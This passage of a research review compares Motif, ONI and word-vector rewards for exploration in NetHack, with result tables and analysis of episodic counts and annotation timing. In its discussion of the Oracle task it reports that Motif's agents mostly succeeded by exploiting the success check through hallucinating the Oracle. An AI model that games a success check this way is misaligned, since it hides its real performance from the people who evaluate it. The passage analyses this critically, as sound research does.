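The Gold Collector prompt, which raised messages about doors as well as coins, offers some further support. Klissarov's group thinks the language model associated doors with gold behind them. That is plausible, but the message "It's solid stone." also rose, and it has no obvious connection with gold.

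The rankings and the better exploration of agents trained on them are measured results, but the claim that anticipatory rewards cause the better exploration is an inference. Setting the reward for door messages to zero and retraining the agent could test it.

### Motif against novelty bonuses

Klissarov and colleagues compared Motif with agents trained on the task reward alone and with agents that also received a bonus from Random Network Distillation (RND). They averaged each result over ten training runs. The staircase tasks give a reward of 50 for reaching the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon.

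| Task | Task reward alone | With RND | With Motif's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Learns | Little or no gain | Much higher score |
| Staircase, level 2 | Learns more slowly than Motif | Best final success rate | Learns fastest, but ends below RND |
| Staircase, levels 3 and 4 | Never succeeds | Never succeeds | Succeeds in a substantial share of episodes |
| Oracle | No meaningful progress | No meaningful progress | About 30% success |

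The most surprising result is that, on the Score task, agents trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. The score-trained agents hurried downstairs and met monsters they were too weak to fight, while the Motif agents killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer. Agents trained on both rewards scored highest. They used the same fighting skills further down the dungeon, where they collected more gold and points but died sooner than the agents trained on Motif's reward alone.

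The score was highest when the extrinsic reward had a weight of about 0.1, the same as the intrinsic reward. As the extrinsic weight increased, the score fell until it was no better than with the extrinsic reward alone.

RND's better final result on the easiest staircase task suggests that a novelty bonus is enough when the goal is close. RND's failure on the third and fourth levels is stronger evidence for Motif, because the researchers tried six weights for RND.

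They also tested a flat reward of 1 for every message and two newer novelty methods, E3B and NovelD, with 12 combinations of settings each. None of these significantly beat the task reward on the Score task or made progress on the Oracle task. However, some of the baselines made gains on the level 4 staircase task when combined with the task reward, so success on that task doesn't always require a language model.

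The Oracle result is the hardest to interpret, because Motif's agents mostly succeeded by hallucinating the Oracle on the first level. No baseline found this exploit, which suggests that Motif's agents explored widely. *AI Finds A Way* repeats the researchers' speculation that the intrinsic reward led the agent to rarer game mechanics. But this is exploration of the game's mechanics rather than of the dungeon. On the corrected task, agents with both rewards succeeded less often, and agents with only the intrinsic reward did only slightly better than the baselines. The staircase results are therefore better evidence that Motif's reward takes an agent deeper.

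### The direct comparison with ONI

Zheng and colleagues trained Motif, all three versions of ONI and an agent that received only the extrinsic reward, using the same policy network for each. The tasks were Score, Oracle and the staircase tasks for levels 3 and 4 (StaircaseLvl3 and StaircaseLvl4). Every agent trained for 2 billion steps, and each result is an average over five runs with a 95% confidence interval.

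Zheng and colleagues present these results as learning curves. The last column below gives the highest value marked on each plot's axis, which is a rough guide to how well the best agents did.

| Task | ONI-classification compared with Motif | Highest value marked |
|---|---|---|
| Score | About equal | 2,000 points |
| StaircaseLvl3 | About equal | 80% success |
| StaircaseLvl4 | About equal | 80% success |
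| Oracle | Worse, but still good | 40% success |

The agent with only the extrinsic reward did reasonably well on the Score task and failed completely on the other three, where all three versions of ONI did significantly better. ONI's agents started without a dataset, so this is good evidence that labels from an agent's own play can support exploration from the first step. Motif's curves leave out the steps used to collect its dataset.

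With five runs per method, "about equal" is a fairly loose finding. If each method's success rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across runs, the standard error of the difference between two methods is $15\sqrt{2/5} \approx 9.5$ points, and the 95% interval extends about 19 points either side. The experiment could therefore miss a 10-point difference in success rate.

The researchers also trained agents on the intrinsic reward alone and measured their progress by experience level, dungeon level, gold, and the number of different locations visited. ONI-classification beat Motif on three of the four measures. This comparison is cleaner because the agents have no success check to exploit and no extrinsic reward to balance against the intrinsic one.

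The comparison favors Motif in one way, because Motif's dataset came from agents trained on the game score. ONI still did better on most measures.

All of these agents stayed in the early game. The deepest dungeon level marked on the plot is 3, and the Oracle is more than five levels down. The results don't show which pipeline would explore better deeper in the dungeon, where a dataset of early play would be missing more of the messages.

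### Differences besides timing

Comparing Motif with ONI does not isolate the effect of annotation timing. ONI-classification also changes the question the annotator answers and the form of the reward. ONI-ranking is closer to Motif but still differs in several settings.

| | Motif | ONI-ranking | ONI-classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| When labels arrive | Before training | During training | During training |
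| Label | Which of two captions is better | Which of two captions is better | Helpful or unhelpful |
| Reward | Graded | Graded | 0 or 1 |
| Source of captions | Score-trained agents | The agent's own play | The agent's own play |
| Captions sent to the annotator | Random pairs from a fixed sample | Random pairs from a growing list | Newest unlabelled caption first |
| Reward model's input | Message | Message and game state | Message |
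| Normalisation | Fixed | Running mean and standard deviation | None |
| Intrinsic weight on sparse tasks | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

These differences could hide an effect of timing or make it look as if there is one when there isn't. For example, online labels might help the agent while yes-or-no labels hurt it, so that ONI-classification performs about as well as Motif. ONI-ranking keeps the pairwise labels, but it has to learn from a more complicated input, and its normalisation changes during the run. It did not perform significantly better than ONI-classification.

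The weights in the last row aren't directly comparable, because the rewards have different scales. A message with a normalised score of 2 adds 0.2 to the total in Motif, and a helpful message adds 0.4 in ONI-classification. Zheng and colleagues tested several weights for ONI on these tasks, but it isn't clear whether they did the same for Motif. Some of ONI's success could therefore come from better tuning.

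The set of actions may also matter. ONI's experiments used a version of NetHack with added commands for drinking potions, improving skills and casting spells. If the rerun of Motif used its original dataset, that dataset could lack some of the messages these commands produce. This would be a drawback of labelling a fixed dataset, but collecting new data with the right commands would easily avoid it.

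The possibility of hallucinated successes adds further uncertainty to the Oracle task, the only one on which Motif beat ONI-classification.

A cleaner experiment would use ONI-ranking's code for both conditions. One group of agents would learn from pairs drawn from their own play, and the other from the same number of pairs from a fixed dataset. Both groups would use the same annotator, prompt, reward-model input and intrinsic weight. A second fixed dataset, recorded from an ONI run, would help show whether any difference came from the timing or the source of the captions.

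In the closest existing test, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues replaced the episodic count with a sequence-based reward, which worked only with labels collected during training. This is good evidence that the timing of annotation can matter a great deal when the reward has to discourage repetition by itself. Timing seems to matter less in the comparison between Motif and ONI, perhaps because both use an episodic count.

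### A reward made from word vectors

Zheng and colleagues also tested their simplified version of ELLM, called ELLM-BoW after "bag of words". Without calling a language model, it adds up the word vectors in each text and measures how closely the caption's total points in the same direction as the goal's:

$$r^{\text{int}}(o_t) = \frac{1}{N(c_t)^3}\cdot\frac{e(c_t)\cdot e(g)}{\|e(c_t)\|\,\|e(g)\|}, \qquad e(c) = \sum_i x_i.$$

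Here $c_t$ is the caption, $g$ is the goal text, $x_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th word and $N(c_t)$ is the episodic count. The second fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two totals point in the same direction.

This baseline matched or came close to Motif and ONI on the four tasks. The default goal text probably helped, because it mentions killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs. Messages such as "You kill the newt!" and "You descend the stairs." contain closely related words, so word similarity alone should earn them a high reward.

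The result weakens the case for either pipeline on these tasks. If adding up word vectors is nearly enough, the tasks are a weak test of how good an annotator's labels are or when they should arrive. A flat reward for every message would have been a useful addition to ONI's experiments. That reward failed on the Oracle task in Motif's experiments, whereas ELLM-BoW did well on that task in ONI's, but the two sets of experiments used different commands and annotators.

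ELLM-BoW has a clear weakness when the goal depends on word order. Consider the goals "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold". Both contain the same seven words, so their vectors have the same sum:

$$x_{\text{collect}} + x_{\text{gold}} + x_{\text{but}} + x_{\text{do}} + x_{\text{not}} + x_{\text{kill}} + x_{\text{monsters}}.$$

Every caption would therefore get the same reward under either goal. The goal texts in the experiment were longer and used slightly different words, but both mentioned gold, combat and killing monsters. ELLM-BoW produced two agents that collected nearly the same amount of gold and killed nearly the same number of monsters, whereas ONI-retrieval produced one agent that concentrated on gold and another on fighting.

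ONI did have some extra help from the relabelled examples in its prompts, which ELLM-BoW has no way to use.

Agents trained to tell the goals apart didn't necessarily collect more gold. The highest amount marked on the plot is 8 pieces for ONI's two agents and 15 for ELLM-BoW's. This is probably because both goals also ruled out going down the dungeon, where the agent would find more gold. ONI's annotator could understand this as a prohibition. In ELLM-BoW, the words "go down the dungeon" pull the goal's vector towards messages about descending, even though "never" comes before them.

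### How much the episodic count does

The episodic count is essential to Motif and ELLM-BoW. Klissarov and colleagues varied the count's exponent on the Score task and found that Motif was robust to most values but failed at zero. An exponent of zero removes the count, and the agent then seeks weapons and armour it can't use. When Zheng and colleagues removed the count from ELLM-BoW, its success rate fell to zero on all three sparse-reward tasks.

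With an exponent of 3, a message whose reward stays the same within an episode earns a total of that reward multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{27} + \frac{1}{64} + \cdots \approx 1.202.$$

The first three terms add up to 1.162. The remaining terms add up to less than $\int_3^\infty x^{-3}\,dx = 1/18 \approx 0.056$, so the total can't exceed 1.218 however often the message repeats. The table shows how the exponent changes the total for a message worth 1 on its first appearance.

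| Exponent | Total after 10 appearances | Total after 1,000 appearances | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no count) | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 1 | 2.93 | 7.49 | None |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.645 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.202 |

The cap makes the annotator's judgements reward variety. If the message for each kind of monster is worth 1, an agent that kills 1,000 newts in an episode earns about 1.2, while an agent that kills one monster of each of ten kinds earns 10. New levels have new monsters and objects, so the cap probably encourages the agent to move on even when no message mentions the next level.

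Resetting the count each episode also suits NetHack. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared episodic novelty bonuses, based on the current episode, with global ones, based on all of an agent's training. Episodic bonuses worked better when episodes shared little structure, and global bonuses worked better when they shared more. NetHack generates a new dungeon each time, so opening a door is useful in every episode. If Motif's count never reset, the hundredth door opened during training would earn a millionth of the original reward.

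Episodic counts alone were not enough on the Oracle task. NovelD uses them and failed, as did a version of Motif that gave every message a reward of 1. The annotator's choice of messages therefore matters on that task, though with the default prompt this may be partly because it helped the agent find the exploit. On the staircase tasks, the published results leave it unclear how much of Motif's or ONI's success comes from the labels and how much from the count.

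### Delayed rewards and familiar places

In an online run, a discovery earns no label-based reward until the annotator has labeled it. How much this slows exploration depends on how rare the discovery is. In a run of 2 billion steps, an event that happens once every 10 million steps would occur about 200 times. If the first occurrence earns nothing, the agent loses one learning opportunity in 200. An event that happens once every 500 million steps would occur only four times, so the agent would lose a quarter of its opportunities by missing the first.

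The agent also has no incentive to repeat an unlabelled event, so a rare discovery stays rare for longer. In ONI-retrieval, an unlabelled caption goes back into the queue when the agent sees it again, giving it another chance to be labelled. ONI-classification can sometimes avoid the delay, which may partly explain its advantage over retrieval. But it also rewards captions that never get a label, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

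A fixed dataset, by contrast, should help early in training. Motif's agent gets a reward the first time it goes downstairs, because other agents have already produced the resulting message and the annotator has compared it with other messages. Later, the reward could hold the agent back by favouring places that the recorded agents already reached, much as SENSEI's reward reinforced some habits of the agent that supplied its images.

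An agent trained on the learned reward can still outperform the recorded agents. Klissarov and colleagues report that Motif significantly outperformed the agent that generated its dataset, sometimes doubling that agent's performance. If the reward model scores useful events correctly, the new agent can produce more of them in one episode than any recorded agent did. A bigger problem would be a dataset that lacks some useful kind of event.

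The comparison between Motif and ONI is a weak test of that problem because its tasks take place early in the game, where ten stages of score-trained play probably cover most of the important messages. MaestroMotif got further using labels collected beforehand, with help from human games, but it has no online version for comparison. Online annotation's advantage in unfamiliar parts of the game is therefore still only inferred from how the two pipelines work.

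### Other environments

No published work seems to compare Motif and ONI outside NetHack. Later experiments in other environments mostly compare offline annotation with other kinds of methods.

SENSEI is the most relevant, since it applies Motif's method to images. In the example episodes that Sancaktar and colleagues plotted, its reward peaked when the agent picked up a key in MiniHack or opened a drawer in Robodesk. Motif rewards the same sort of useful intermediate events. The world models that SENSEI's agents learned while exploring also helped them learn later tasks quickly. These results suggest that labelling a fixed dataset can guide exploration without text captions, but SENSEI had no version that labelled images during training.

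*What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) used Motif as a baseline for an agent that builds a library of symbolic rules and plans with them. A language model proposes new rules, and the agent keeps the ones that help it achieve more goals when it acts on its plans. This agent transferred what it had learned to new tasks better than Motif did. The two systems differ in their whole method of learning, so the comparison gives little indication of whether Motif would have done better with labels collected during training.
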